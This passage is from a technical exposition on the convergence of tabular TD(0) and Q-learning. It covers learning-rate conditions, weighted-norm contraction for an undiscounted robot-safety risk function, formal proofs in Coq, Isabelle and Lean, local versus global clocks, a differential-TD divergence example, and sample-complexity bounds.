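With a rate of 1/n at the nth visit, W(x) is the plain average of the noise at the visits to x. Suppose for now that the variance of the noise never exceeds some constant K. Writing α for α_t(x), the expected square of W then satisfies

E[W_{t+1}(x)² | past] ≤ (1 − α) · W_t(x)² + α²K.

Expanding the square also produces a term proportional to α · W_t(x) · w_t, whose expected value is zero because the learner fixes the rate before the noise is drawn. The doubled rate for failures violates this condition, so the proof fails at this step.

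By the condition on the squares, the terms α²K add up to at most KC, so the total disturbance is finite. Robbins and Siegmund proved in 1971 that a nonnegative quantity obeying such an inequality converges with probability one, and that the amounts the inequality subtracts, here α · W_t(x)², have a finite sum. If W_t(x)² converged to a positive limit, that sum would be infinite, because the sum of the rates is infinite. So W_t(x) converges to zero with probability one.

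The argument resembles the one that Robbins and Monro gave for the expected squared distance, but it follows a single run and so proves convergence with probability one. With a constant rate of 0.5, the variance of W(x) would instead settle at a third of the variance of the noise. For the noise at B, this gives a typical error of about 0.22, nearly as large as the risk of 0.25.

**The estimates stay bounded.** The constant K exists only if the estimates are bounded, because the noise contains the estimate for the next state. For a safety function, if the estimates start between 0 and 1 and no rate exceeds 1, they stay between 0 and 1, because each update averages the old estimate with a target that also lies in that interval.

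General costs require more work. Suppose that each expected one-step cost is at most 1 in size and γ = 0.9. If the largest entry in the table has size M, no expected target exceeds 0.9M + 1 in size. Once M is 20 or more, this is at most 0.95M, so only noise can make M grow. Tsitsiklis keeps a ceiling on the size of the estimates and raises it only when an estimate exceeds it by more than about 5 per cent. The noise divided by the current ceiling has bounded variance, so its average goes to zero by the argument above. If the estimates were unbounded, the ceiling would rise infinitely often. But after some time the averaged noise is less than 5 per cent of the ceiling, so the estimates can no longer exceed the ceiling by enough to raise it. The estimates are therefore bounded.

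In their proof, Jaakkola and colleagues instead rescale the whole process whenever it passes a fixed limit, and show that the rescaled process converges. It therefore passes the limit only finitely often, so the original process differs from it by a finite factor and converges too.

**The errors enter ever smaller boxes.** Suppose that after some time no estimate is wrong by more than D. Every expected target is then wrong by at most γD. Start the table W afresh at this point, and let Y(x) be a number that starts at D and moves towards γD at the learning rate for x:

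Y_{t+1}(x) = (1 − α_t(x)) · Y_t(x) + α_t(x) · γD.

Induction over the steps shows that the error of the estimate for x never exceeds Y_t(x) + |W_t(x)|. The distance from Y_t(x) to γD is the initial distance times the product of the factors 1 − α_t(x) so far. That product goes to zero exactly when the rates sum to infinity or some rate equals 1. With the rates 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the product would converge to about 0.29, the share of the initial guess that remained in the earlier example, so Y_t(x) would not converge to γD.

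Since W also goes to zero, the error for x eventually stays below a bound only slightly larger than γD. If γ = 0.9, we can use 0.95D. There are finitely many states, so eventually all their errors stay below this bound, and we can repeat the argument with 0.95D in place of D. After 90 rounds, the bound is less than a hundredth of D. It goes to zero as the rounds continue, so the estimates converge to the true values.

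A new round can begin only when every state's estimate has entered the current box. Until then, a wrong estimate in a rarely visited state can still affect its neighbours' targets. The proof guarantees that every round ends, but the time this takes varies between runs, and the proof gives no bound on it.

### The undiscounted case

The safety function is undiscounted, and with γ = 1 the contraction is no longer obvious. In the corridor of 20 states that leads to A, the expected target in each state is the estimate for the next state. If all the estimates are too high by 0.1, the expected targets in the corridor are also too high by 0.1, so the largest error does not shrink.

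Certain termination restores the contraction, provided that one measures errors differently. Give each non-terminal state a positive weight v(x), and let the size of an error table e be the largest value of |e(x)| / v(x). This is the weighted maximum norm. Tsitsiklis takes the existence of suitable weights from earlier work by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. One choice that always works is the expected number of steps until the end of the run, which satisfies

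v(x) = 1 + Σ_y p_π(x, y) v(y),

where the sum covers the non-terminal states. These numbers are finite because, in a finite chain that is certain to terminate, the probability of still being under way falls geometrically. If |e(y)| is at most d · v(y) for every y, then the error of the expected target in x is at most

d · Σ_y p_π(x, y) v(y) = d · (v(x) − 1).

Applying F multiplies the error, relative to v(x), by at most 1 − 1/v(x). The largest of these factors is less than 1, so F is a contraction in the weighted norm.

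For the A–B chain, the equations v(A) = 1 + 0.5 · v(B) and v(B) = 1 + 0.4 · v(A) have the solution v(A) = 1.875 and v(B) = 1.75. The factor is 0.875/1.875, or about 0.467, so one application of F removes more than half of the weighted error. This chain is an easy case because at least half of the steps from either state end the run, so even equal weights give a contraction, with a factor of 0.5. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.894 and give a factor of √0.2, or about 0.447.

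The corridor needs unequal weights. Its first state is 21.875 steps from the end on average, so the weights run from 21.875 at the start to 1.875 at A and 1.75 at B, and the factor is about 0.954. With 500 states in the corridor, the factor rises to 0.998, and each round of the box argument removes at most about 0.2 per cent of the error. The conclusion is the same in all these chains, but the guaranteed progress per round varies widely.

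The rest of the proof still works. The boxes now have sides proportional to the weights, so the bound on the error is larger in states from which runs last longer. The learner must hold the estimates for terminal states at zero, as before. The expected number of steps from state C is infinite because C leads only to itself. No other weights would work for C either, because any number satisfies its equation.

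Tsitsiklis assumes a monotone map, which gives another way to draw the boxes. The expected target in TD(0) is monotone because probabilities cannot be negative. In the A–B chain, both states start with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1. Each round moves every limit halfway to the expected target calculated from the old limits. After two rounds, the box runs from 0.025 to 0.575 for A and from 0.15 to 0.65 for B. The limits converge to 0.125 for A and 0.25 for B, and so do the estimates.

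This variant is useful in Q-learning, where some policies might never terminate. Tsitsiklis allows such policies if at least one other policy is certain to terminate and every policy that might not terminate has an infinite expected cost from some state. In a search for the shortest route, for example, driving in circles forever has an infinite cost. The variant does not help with a safety function, because the total cost of a run is at most 1 and so no policy has an infinite expected cost. Every policy must therefore be certain to terminate. TD(0) involves only one policy, so only that policy must be certain to terminate.

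### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a practical reason to use one here: several published convergence proofs in this field have been wrong. A major result in a 2012 paper on actor-critic algorithms was false, and the second edition of a well-known textbook on stochastic approximation fixes a major gap in the first.

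Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, used the proof assistant Coq to check a theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956. It concerns a single unknown number x* and a sequence of estimates

X_{n+1} = T_n(X_1, …, X_n) + W_n,

where T_n is the expected next estimate and W_n is noise. The noise has mean zero given the past, and its expected squares have a finite sum. The distance from T_n to x* is at most the larger of a_n and

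(1 + b_n) · |X_n − x*| − g_n.

Here a_n, b_n and g_n are nonnegative, a_n goes to zero, the b_n have a finite sum, and the g_n sum to infinity. The estimates then converge to x* with probability one. Learning rates are not mentioned, but both Robbins–Monro conditions appear in another form. The noise in each update is proportional to the rate, so the total noise variance is finite when the squared rates have a finite sum. The pull g_n is also proportional to the rate, so the g_n sum to infinity when the rates do, which lets the estimate move any distance.

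Vajjha and colleagues checked one version with fixed sequences and one in which the sequences and T_n may be random. They also checked a corollary in which the pull is proportional to the remaining distance. The table W in the proof above has this form, and Jaakkola and colleagues derive their version of that step from Dvoretzky's theorem. The Coq proof therefore covers the averaged noise, including random rates for each state, but not the boundedness argument for general costs or the boxes, where the estimate for one state depends on the estimates for others. Vajjha and colleagues left Q-learning for future work. In *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning* (2024), Chevallier formalised Dvoretzky's theorem in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and proposed a proof for Q-learning but did not carry it out.

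Zhang sees a substantial gap between Dvoretzky's theorem and the version of Q-learning that Chevallier had in mind, in which all state-action pairs share one rate α_t. One would first have to prove that, for each pair, the rates used when it is visited sum to infinity. This is true under moderate assumptions about the chain but hard to formalise, because it requires a probability space for infinitely long runs.

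Zhang built that space in the proof assistant Lean and completed the first machine-checked proofs for Q-learning and for linear TD, the form of TD(0) that estimates values from features of the states. A table is the special case with one feature per state. Both proofs use a formal version of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, with the squared distance from the solution in place of the W² used above. The noise here is the difference between the observed update and its long-run average over all states, and it is harder to handle because it does not have mean zero given the current state. Zhang therefore groups the steps into blocks long enough for the chain to approach its long-run behaviour. One formula for the expected update a few steps ahead took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project.

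| Formalisation | Result | Step sizes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vajjha and colleagues, Coq | Dvoretzky's theorem for one unknown | Fixed or random, if the pull sums to infinity and the noise variances have a finite sum | Any noise with mean zero given the past |
| Chevallier, Isabelle | Dvoretzky's theorem | Limited by Dvoretzky's conditions | Noise as in Dvoretzky's theorem; no Markov chain |
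| Zhang, Lean, single run | Linear TD and Q-learning, γ < 1 | 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1, the same for all states | One run under a fixed policy; every state reachable from every other, no fixed cycle length |
| Zhang, Lean, independent samples | Linear TD and Q-learning, γ < 1 | Any shared sequence that meets the Robbins–Monro conditions | Independent draws |

The A–B chain fits Zhang's theorem for single runs after three changes. Each time an episode ends, a new one must start in A. The hazard and the goal must have zero features, which fixes their estimates at zero. The cost can depend only on the state just left, so on leaving B the learner must use the known failure probability, κ(B) = 0.2, as the cost instead of waiting to observe a failure. With these changes, TD(0) estimates the discounted risk.

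The theorem does not cover the undiscounted safety function or learning rates based on visit counts. Zhang leaves these rates out because practitioners seldom use them. The theorem also excludes the shared rate 1/(t + 2), because it requires ν to be less than 1. This rate has a conventional proof, which Zhang expects to be straightforward to formalise. For a table with several states, γ = 1 and a separate rate for each state, we still rely on the conventional convergence proofs by Jaakkola and colleagues and by Tsitsiklis.

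## Which learning rates and visiting patterns meet the conditions

The convergence proofs assume that both Robbins–Monro conditions hold in every state. Whether they hold depends on how the learning rate falls and how often the process returns to each state.

### The demand on visits

The condition Σ_t α_t(x) = ∞ requires infinitely many visits to x, because only visits to x add to the sum and each adds at most 1. If the process leaves B ten times and never returns, the estimate for B stays at its value after the tenth update. There is an 11 per cent chance that none of those ten steps entered the hazard, and in that case a table that started at zero still has an estimated risk of zero for every state.

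A chain is irreducible if it can get from every state to every other. If it also has finitely many states, then with probability one it visits every state infinitely often. This is because for each state x there are a number of steps m and a positive probability p such that, from any state, the chain visits x within the next m steps with probability at least p. The probability of missing x for k · m steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. *Convergence of Batch Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation With Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Karandikar and Vidyasagar, 2021) uses irreducibility to replace the usual assumption that the random sums of learning rates behave as required. Irreducibility is easier to check because it depends only on which transitions are possible.

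Every run in a safety problem ends at a hazard or a goal, so the process is not irreducible. Restarting it after each run solves this. If each new episode of the A–B chain starts in A, half of all episodes visit B, and the probability that n episodes in a row miss B is 0.5ⁿ. In the long run, two thirds of the updates go to A and one third to B.

Restarts do not help a state that no episode can reach. If we add a state U that leads to A, but no state leads to U and no episode starts there, the estimate for U keeps its initial value forever, although the true risk is 0.125. Starting the table at zero prevents false alarms in harmless regions such as C, but it also makes U look perfectly safe. This error does not spread to states the process keeps visiting, because the estimate for U enters only the targets of states that lead to U, and a process that kept visiting such a state would also keep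 visiting U. The table can therefore be accurate for states the process keeps visiting and arbitrary elsewhere, and we can tell these entries apart only by checking the visit counts.

### Five schedules

If the learning rate at the nth visit to a state is n^−ω, the sum of the rates is infinite exactly when ω is at most 1, and the sum of their squares is finite exactly when ω is greater than 1/2. Both conditions therefore hold exactly when 1/2 < ω ≤ 1.

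| Rate at the nth visit | Sum of the rates | Sum of their squares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | Infinite | 1.64 | Meets both conditions |
| n^−0.6 | Infinite | 5.59 | Meets both conditions |
| n^−0.4 | Infinite | Infinite | Violates the second |
| 0.05 | Infinite | Infinite | Violates the second |
| 1/(n + 1)² | 0.64 | 0.08 | Violates the first |

The last schedule moves the estimate too little in total. After N visits, the estimate is a weighted average of the initial guess and the N targets, and the weight of the initial guess is

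(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(N + 1)²) = (N + 2) / (2(N + 1)).

The weight on the initial estimate is 0.75 after one visit and about 0.55 after ten, and it never falls below one half. If a cautious engineer starts the estimate for B at 1, it stays above 0.5 forever, although the true risk is 0.25, and an estimate that starts at 0 never reaches 0.5. The other half of the weight falls mostly on the earliest targets, and the first target alone contributes one sixth of the final weight.

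The first condition cannot be weakened. If the rates have a finite sum and are all below 1, the initial guess always keeps some weight. The estimate still converges, but to a value that depends on that guess.

A constant rate has the opposite fault, because the estimate never stops responding to noise. If the noise at a state has variance σ², the averaged noise settles at a variance of σ² · α/(2 − α). At B, σ² is about 0.144 when the table is correct. If the estimate for A stays correct, a rate of 0.04 leaves a typical error of 0.054 and a rate of 0.01 leaves 0.027, so quartering the rate halves the error. In *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the distribution of the estimates approaches a fixed one at a geometric rate. For small α, this fixed distribution is close to normal around the solution, with a spread proportional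 to √α. They write that TD learning with a table typically meets their assumptions about the data. But the noise in their model does not depend on the current estimates, whereas in TD(0) it contains the estimate for the next state, so the result describes TD(0) only approximately.

The rate n^−0.4 violates the second condition too, but it does fall to zero, and for a table of safety estimates that is enough. The second condition serves only to make the averaged noise W vanish, and a safety function has bounded noise. Targets and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so no noise term exceeds 1 in size. After N visits, W is a weighted sum of N such terms. The weights add up to at most 1, and the largest is the latest, N^−0.4. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound for sums of this kind, then gives

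P(|W| > d) ≤ 2 · exp(−d² · N^0.4 / 2)

for any tolerance d. These probabilities have a finite sum over N, so with probability one W exceeds d only finitely often. The rest of the convergence proof is unchanged.

This argument needs bounded noise and rates indexed by visits. Other theorems with weaker conditions need more care. *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (Blaser, Wang and Zhang, 2026) requires only that the rates decrease slowly to zero and have an infinite sum. The rate n^−0.4 satisfies these conditions as worded, but the paper's examples have exponents above 0.5. *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (Antrobius and Zhang, 2026) restates the conditions and adds that the squared rates must have a finite sum.

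Karandikar and Vidyasagar relax a different assumption, that the noise has mean zero. They allow bias as long as the sum of each step's bias times its learning rate is finite. Suppose a sensor for forbidden states improves with use, so the bias at the nth visit is 1/√n. With a learning rate of 1/n, the products n^−1.5 have a finite sum, and the bias does not change the limit. If the sensor instead always misses one failure in ten, and the missed failures still end the run, the estimates converge to 0.225 for B and 0.1125 for A, 10% below the true risks.

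### A comparison on a known chain

Rawat tested four schedules on a small maintenance problem in which the policy keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one. With γ = 0.9 and rewards in place of costs, the exact values are 5.3448 and 4.3103. Rawat ran tabular TD(0) for 20,000 steps under each schedule with each of 20 random seeds, and recorded the larger of the two final errors.

| Rate at the nth visit | Robbins–Monro conditions | Mean final error | Standard error |
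|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Second violated | 0.1711 | 0.0220 |
| 1/n | Both met | 1.7125 | 0.0235 |
| n^−0.7 | Both met | 0.0450 | 0.0057 |
| 1/n² | First violated | 4.0291 | 0.0229 |

After 20,000 steps, the error under the rate 1/n is ten times that under the constant rate, even though 1/n meets both conditions and the constant rate violates one. The conditions concern the limit, and 20,000 steps are far from it. An error shared by both states shrinks slowly, because the estimate for the next state is wrong by the same amount and discounting removes only a tenth of it. The rates for each state add up to only about 10 under 1/n, compared with about 50 under n^−0.7.

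When the learning rate is 1/n², it starts at 1, so the first target replaces the initial guess. The later factors, 1 − 1/n² for n ≥ 2, multiply to one half. In the limit, half the weight therefore stays on that first target, which was calculated when the table had barely been updated.

Rawat also ran Q-learning on the same engine with a learning rate of n^−0.6, updating every state-action pair in each of 40,000 rounds. Over ten seeds, the mean error fell from 4.81 after the first round to 0.031. Updating every pair in each round guarantees that the visiting condition is met, so this experiment tests only the learning-rate schedule.

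### Local and global clocks

So far the rate has depended on the number of visits to the state in question, which Karandikar and Vidyasagar call a local clock. With a global clock, the rate depends instead on the total number of steps. Both clocks use a sequence β₁, β₂, … fixed in advance. A local clock uses β_n for the nth visit to any state, while a global clock uses β_t for the update at step t, whichever state the process has just left.

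If every state is visited infinitely often, each state uses the whole sequence of rates under a local clock, so both sums are the same for every state. Under a global clock, each state uses only the rates from the steps when it is visited. The sum of their squares is still finite, because it is part of a finite sum of positive numbers, but the sum of the rates may no longer be infinite.

Under the global rate 1/t, a state that the process visits at every tenth step receives rates that sum to 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/30 + …, which is a tenth of the harmonic series and therefore infinite. A state that it visits only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … receives rates that sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so about 29 per cent of the initial guess remains in the estimate forever. A local clock would give the same visits the rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, which meet both conditions. But the first million steps include only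 19 such visits, so the estimate would still be based on only 19 targets.

A global clock can fail even when visits are more frequent than this. If the process visits a state with probability 1/√t at step t, it does so about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stops. With the global rate 1/t, the expected sum of the rates used at those visits is only about 2.6. This pattern can arise when a learner explores less and less, but not in a finite irreducible chain under a fixed policy, where the process visits each state with a steady long-run frequency.

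For irreducible chains, Karandikar and Vidyasagar prove that discounted TD learning converges with either clock if the learning rates meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. With a global clock, they also require that the rates never increase. Otherwise, the rates used at one state can have a finite sum even though the full sequence meets both conditions. This happens, for example, when a process alternates between two states and the rate is 1/t at even steps and 1/t² at odd steps. If the rates never increase, the rate at each visit to a state is at least as large as every rate between that visit and the next, so the rates used at a regularly visited state also have an infinite sum. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents the underlying result as a theorem about irreducible chains.

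Sources disagree about which clock the older proofs used. Karandikar and Vidyasagar write that Tsitsiklis's paper used a global clock, while Antrobius and Zhang list it among those that used local clocks. The theorem restricts only the resulting rates α_t(x), so it covers both kinds of clock.

Antrobius and Zhang point out that practitioners seldom use local clocks and that the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto never mentions them. In many larger systems, a global clock is the only option. Blaser and colleagues explain that a learner that receives only features of a state may be unable to tell states apart, and so cannot count visits to each one.

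### The differential-equation method

The choice of clock changes the average path of the estimates, which researchers study with a differential equation. Euler's method solves such an equation approximately by taking many small steps, each in the direction the equation gives at the current point. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents the Robbins–Monro procedure as a version of Euler's method with noisy directions. As the learning rates shrink, the noise averages out and the estimates follow the equation more closely. If every solution of the equation converges to the true values, the estimates also converge to them, under further conditions on the noise and the rates.

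For TD(0), let e(x) be the error of the estimate for x, and let s be time measured by the accumulated learning rate. With a local clock and a rate of 1/n, the mean equation is

de(x)/ds = −[e(x) − γ Σ_y p_π(x, y) e(y)].

With a global clock it is

de(x)/ds = −d(x) · [e(x) − γ Σ_y p_π(x, y) e(y)],

where d(x) is the long-run fraction of updates that go to x. Under a local clock, a state with fewer visits has a larger rate at each of them. After t steps it has had about d(x) · t visits, so its rate is about 1/(d(x) · t), and the two effects cancel. They cancel exactly only for rates of the 1/n type. With n^−0.6, a factor of d(x)^0.4 remains.

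Discounting makes the equation stable in all these cases. Suppose the largest error in absolute value is M, in state x, and M is positive. The average error of the possible next states cannot exceed M, so the bracket is at least M − γM, which is positive, and the error at x falls. If M is negative, the error rises towards zero for the same reason. The factor d(x) changes how fast the error moves but not its direction. Antrobius and Zhang state the same fact in matrix form, and they know of no discounted algorithm that converges with a local clock and diverges with a global one.

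If every run is certain to end, the undiscounted safety function behaves similarly once the errors are divided by the weights from the convergence proof. In the A–B chain, the slowest-shrinking combination of errors decays at a rate of 0.55 per unit of s with a local clock and 0.23 with a global clock. Both equations are stable, so the choice of clock affects how quickly the estimates converge but not the values they converge to.

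### Average costs and a counterexample

In tasks without a goal, even a small risk at every step makes eventual failure certain, so the long-run average number of failures per step is more useful than the probability of failure. Let J be this average cost per step. The differential value of a state is the expected sum of each future step's cost minus J, starting from that state. It shows which states are more dangerous than usual, even without discounting or termination.

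The classical TD rule for this problem estimates J from the observed costs alone. Blaser and Zhang (2024), in *Asymptotic and Finite Sample Analysis of Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximations with Markovian Noise*, prove that its table converges with probability one under the global rate 1/(n + 1)^b, for 0.8 < b ≤ 1. The Robbins–Monro conditions also allow smaller exponents, such as 0.6, that this result does not cover. The limit may differ from run to run, because adding the same number to every entry of a solution gives another solution, but the differences between states are the same in every solution.

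Differential TD, which Wan, Naik and Sutton introduced in 2021, estimates J from the full TD error instead. After a step from x_t to x_{t+1} at cost c_t, it calculates

δ_t = c_t − J_t + V_t(x_{t+1}) − V_t(x_t),

adds α_t δ_t to the estimate for x_t, and adds η α_t δ_t to the estimate J_t. The positive number η sets how fast the second estimate moves relative to the first. The rule can also evaluate one policy, the target policy, with data from another, the behaviour policy. It then multiplies both changes by the importance-sampling ratio, which is the target policy's probability of the action taken divided by the behaviour policy's.

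Every change in J_t is η times a change in the table, so J_t always equals η times the sum of the table's entries plus a constant. The correction in each state therefore depends on the errors in all states. With a global clock, the mean equation is

de(x)/ds = −d(x) · [e(x) − Σ_y p_π(x, y) e(y) + η Σ_y e(y)],

where d(x) now comes from the behaviour policy. The argument from the largest error no longer works. If x has the largest error but the errors in the whole table add up to a negative number, the last term pushes e(x) further from zero.

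Wan and colleagues proved convergence for every η with a local clock. Blaser and colleagues proved convergence with the global clock that practitioners use, for every η when the behaviour and target policies are the same. When the policies differ, their proof guarantees convergence only for η below some positive threshold, except in special cases such as a transition matrix whose columns also sum to 1. In an experiment on a 25-square grid with 30 seeds, a version of the rule that looks three steps ahead converged for a wide range of η, although their explicit bound on η was zero there. This suggested that the restriction might be unnecessary, but they warned that related matrices were known to lose stability when η was large.

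Antrobius and Zhang then constructed a chain with 25 states in which the restriction matters. State c represents normal operation, 23 states represent different rare failures, and state b represents a recovery that all the failures share. Under the target policy, the process stays in c with probability 525/526 at each step. Otherwise it moves to a failure state chosen at random, then to b, and then back to c. The behaviour policy visits b and each failure state with frequency ε = 1/550 and spends about 96 per cent of its time in c. It therefore visits each failure state about 22 times as often as the target policy does, as a tester might do deliberately.

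The instability comes from a delayed correction. The failure states contribute 23 of the 25 terms in the sum of errors. With a global clock, c has 526 times as many updates as any other state, so its estimate moves strongly in the opposite direction to that sum. The new estimate passes to b and then to the failure states, and the correction can be too large by the time it reaches them.

Because the failure states are interchangeable, the question reduces to three unknowns, namely the errors of c, of b and of a typical failure state. The possible growth rates z of their combinations, in units of ε, solve

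z³ + (r + 3)z² + (3r + 3)z + 24r = 0, with r = η/ε.

A standard criterion for cubic equations implies that all errors die out exactly when (r + 3)(3r + 3) > 24r, which simplifies to (r − 1)(r − 3) > 0. The equation is therefore stable only if η is below ε or above 3ε. Between these values, the errors oscillate and grow. A successful test at one value of η therefore does not show that all smaller values are stable.

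The experiment used η = 2ε and a learning rate of 0.45/(10,000 + n)^0.6. The reward was zero at every step, so the true differential values were all equal. With a global clock, the estimates oscillated and diverged for all ten seeds. Antrobius and Zhang also ran the rule with a local clock for comparison. The local-clock theorem does not strictly cover this comparison, because one of the conditions they list for it excludes an exponent of 0.6. But the mean equation is still stable in this case, even with the remaining factor of d(x)^0.4.

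They also ran the global clock for a billion steps at four values of η near the two thresholds. Between the halfway point and the end, the size of the table fell from 2.50 to 1.58 at η = 0.85ε and from 2.04 to 0.98 at 3.3ε, and rose from 2.65 to 3.65 at 1.15ε and from 3.38 to 3.80 at 2.7ε. The directions agree with the theory, but the sizes of the changes are weak evidence for it, because the learning rates were so small by then that the equation predicts growth or decay of only 3 to 5 per cent over this period. Oscillation and sampling noise must account for most of the changes, and all four runs used the same sequence of states, so the algebra is much stronger evidence of instability than these runs.

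Antrobius and Zhang expect the pattern of normal operation, rare failures and a common recovery to cause similar instability in other systems. They constructed their example after a random search failed to find one, which suggests that such chains are uncommon, but systems with rare failures may still produce them. An engineer who estimates average costs from another policy's data can avoid this instability with a local clock or a sufficiently small η, though the general theorem gives no explicit bound on η.

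It remains open whether differential TD with a global clock can diverge with probability one. Antrobius and Zhang prove that the mean equation is unstable, but this does not by itself determine how the random estimates behave. Other algorithms whose mean equations fail the usual stability test still converge in a weaker sense, for example to a bounded region or to a limit that depends on the run.

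## How many visits an accurate estimate takes

The convergence theorem concerns only the limit and gives no error bound at any finite time. A learner can meet every condition, update the estimate for B a million times and still be far from the true value. To claim that a robot's risk is below 1 per cent, one therefore needs a further result that relates the size of the error to the number of visits.

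### A slow case in full

Take a single state that always returns to itself at no cost, with γ < 1. Its true value is zero, and the TD target is γ times the current estimate, so there is no noise. With a learning rate of 1/n at the nth visit, which meets both Robbins–Monro conditions, the update is

V_n = V_{n−1} + (1/n)(γV_{n−1} − V_{n−1}) = [1 − (1 − γ)/n] · V_{n−1}.

After n visits, the fraction of the initial error that remains is the product of these factors. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like the natural logarithm of n, so the product shrinks roughly as n^−(1−γ).

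With γ = 0.99, the exponent is 0.01, so about 87 per cent of the initial error remains after a million visits. Reducing the error tenfold requires n^0.01 = 10, or about 10¹⁰⁰ visits. With γ = 0.9, it takes about 10¹⁰. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with a rate of 1/t the learning time of Q-learning grows exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), and gave a simple example in which exponential growth is unavoidable. With a rate of t^−ω, for ω between 1/2 and 1, the growth is only polynomial.

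Estimates of undiscounted risk have the same problem when runs are long. Suppose a robot on patrol stays in one state with probability 0.99 at each step, enters the hazard with probability 0.001 and reaches the goal with probability 0.009. A run lasts 100 steps on average, and the true risk is 0.1. The nth update multiplies the expected error by 1 − 0.01/n. If the estimate starts at zero, its expected value after a million visits is about 0.013, less than a seventh of the true risk. Those visits make up about 10,000 runs, of which about 1,000 end in the hazard. Using the fraction of runs that end in the hazard as the estimate would give about 0.1, with a standard error of 0.003.

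The estimate converges slowly because 99 per cent of the targets are copies of the current estimate. A learning rate of 1/n suits independent observations of the value being estimated, but these targets contain very little new information.

### Larger steps and averaged estimates

A rate that falls more slowly removes the initial error much sooner. In the discounted example with γ = 0.99, a rate of n^−0.6 reduces the initial error tenfold in about 83,000 visits. A rate of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), which here equals 100/(100 + n), takes only 900 visits, because the share of the error remaining after n visits is exactly 100/(100 + n).

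Larger steps also make the estimates noisier. Polyak–Ruppert averaging runs TD(0) with large steps and reports the average of all the estimates so far. The large steps move the estimates away from their starting point, and the averaging cancels most of the noise. For the patrol robot, the noise in the target has a standard deviation of 0.03 when the estimate is correct. After n visits, the error of the average is eventually about 0.03/(0.01 · √n), or 3/√n. The table compares the methods after 100 million visits, or about a million episodes.

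| Method | Expected estimate (true risk 0.1) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 1/n, last estimate | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| Rate n^−0.6, last estimate | 0.100 | 0.0009 |
| Rate n^−0.6, average of all estimates | 0.100 | 0.0003 |
| Share of episodes that failed | 0.100 | 0.0003 |

Averaging makes TD(0) as accurate as counting failures in this example, but no more accurate.

### Early results on rates

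Dayan and Sejnowski gave a convergence rate in 1994. If the learning rate is proportional to n^−r, with r between 1/2 and 1, the error typically shrinks as n^−(r/2). This is why the last estimate in the table improves only as n^−0.3. With r = 1, the error shrinks as n^−0.5, but only if the average update reduces every combination of errors fast enough. In the A–B chain, with every episode starting in A and both states sharing a learning rate of 1/n, the slowest combination shrinks as n^−0.43, so the condition narrowly fails. A learning rate of 2/n satisfies it. Dayan and Sejnowski warned that convergence is often too slow for real problems, especially high-dimensional ones.

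In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (1997), Szepesvari proved a convergence rate that holds with probability one. The theorem assumes that the learner draws state-action pairs independently from a fixed distribution and uses a learning rate of 1/n at the nth visit to each pair. For γ > 1/2, the error is at most of order t^(−R(1−γ)), where R is the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common one. If R(1−γ) is at least 1/2, the bound is instead close to 1/√t. The proof contains the product from the single-state example, which shows that the slow rate comes from the algorithm rather than from a loose argument. Szepesvari notes that the factor R may be too pessimistic.

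Korda and Prashanth (2014), in *On TD(0) with function approximation*, studied rates proportional to c/(c + n). Their bound reaches the best possible order, 1/√n, only if c is large enough relative to an unknown quantity, which for a table is the long-run frequency of the rarest state. Averaging the successive estimates removes the need to know this quantity. With step sizes of order n^−α, their bound for the average is of order n^−(α/2), which approaches 1/√n as α approaches 1, but its constants also become very large.

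### Recent bounds and their assumptions

The strongest results for tables concern a simulator that supplies one independent transition from every state in each round. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that discounted TD(0) then brings every estimate within ε of its true value, with high probability, after a total of about

(number of states) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

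transitions, leaving out constants and logarithms. The result holds for the last estimate, without averaging, under a suitable constant rate or a rate of the form 1/(1 + c(1 − γ)n). *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) gave the first proof that plain TD(0) achieves this order, which no other method can improve in the worst case. Earlier analyses had obtained (1 − γ)⁵ in place of (1 − γ)³.

A simpler proof, which assumes the noise in every target can always be at its maximum, gives (1 − γ)⁴ in the denominator. Chen and colleagues remove one factor of 1 − γ by using the variance of the noise. The discounted variances along a run add up to the variance of its total cost, so they cannot all be at their maximum.

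A safety function is easier to estimate than the worst case because the total cost of a run is at most 1, whereas the worst case allows a cost of 1 at every step. For the patrol robot, an accurate estimate takes about 9/ε² visits with averaging, while the general formula, with 0.01 in place of 1 − γ, would give 1,000,000/ε².

Chen and colleagues also give a bound for Q-learning from a single run, without a simulator. It covers discounted TD(0), which is the case with one action. The required number of steps is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the frequency of the rarest state. If the process is in that state at one step in 10,000, this factor is 10,000. The mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on the current one, adds further steps, and their number hardly depends on the desired accuracy.

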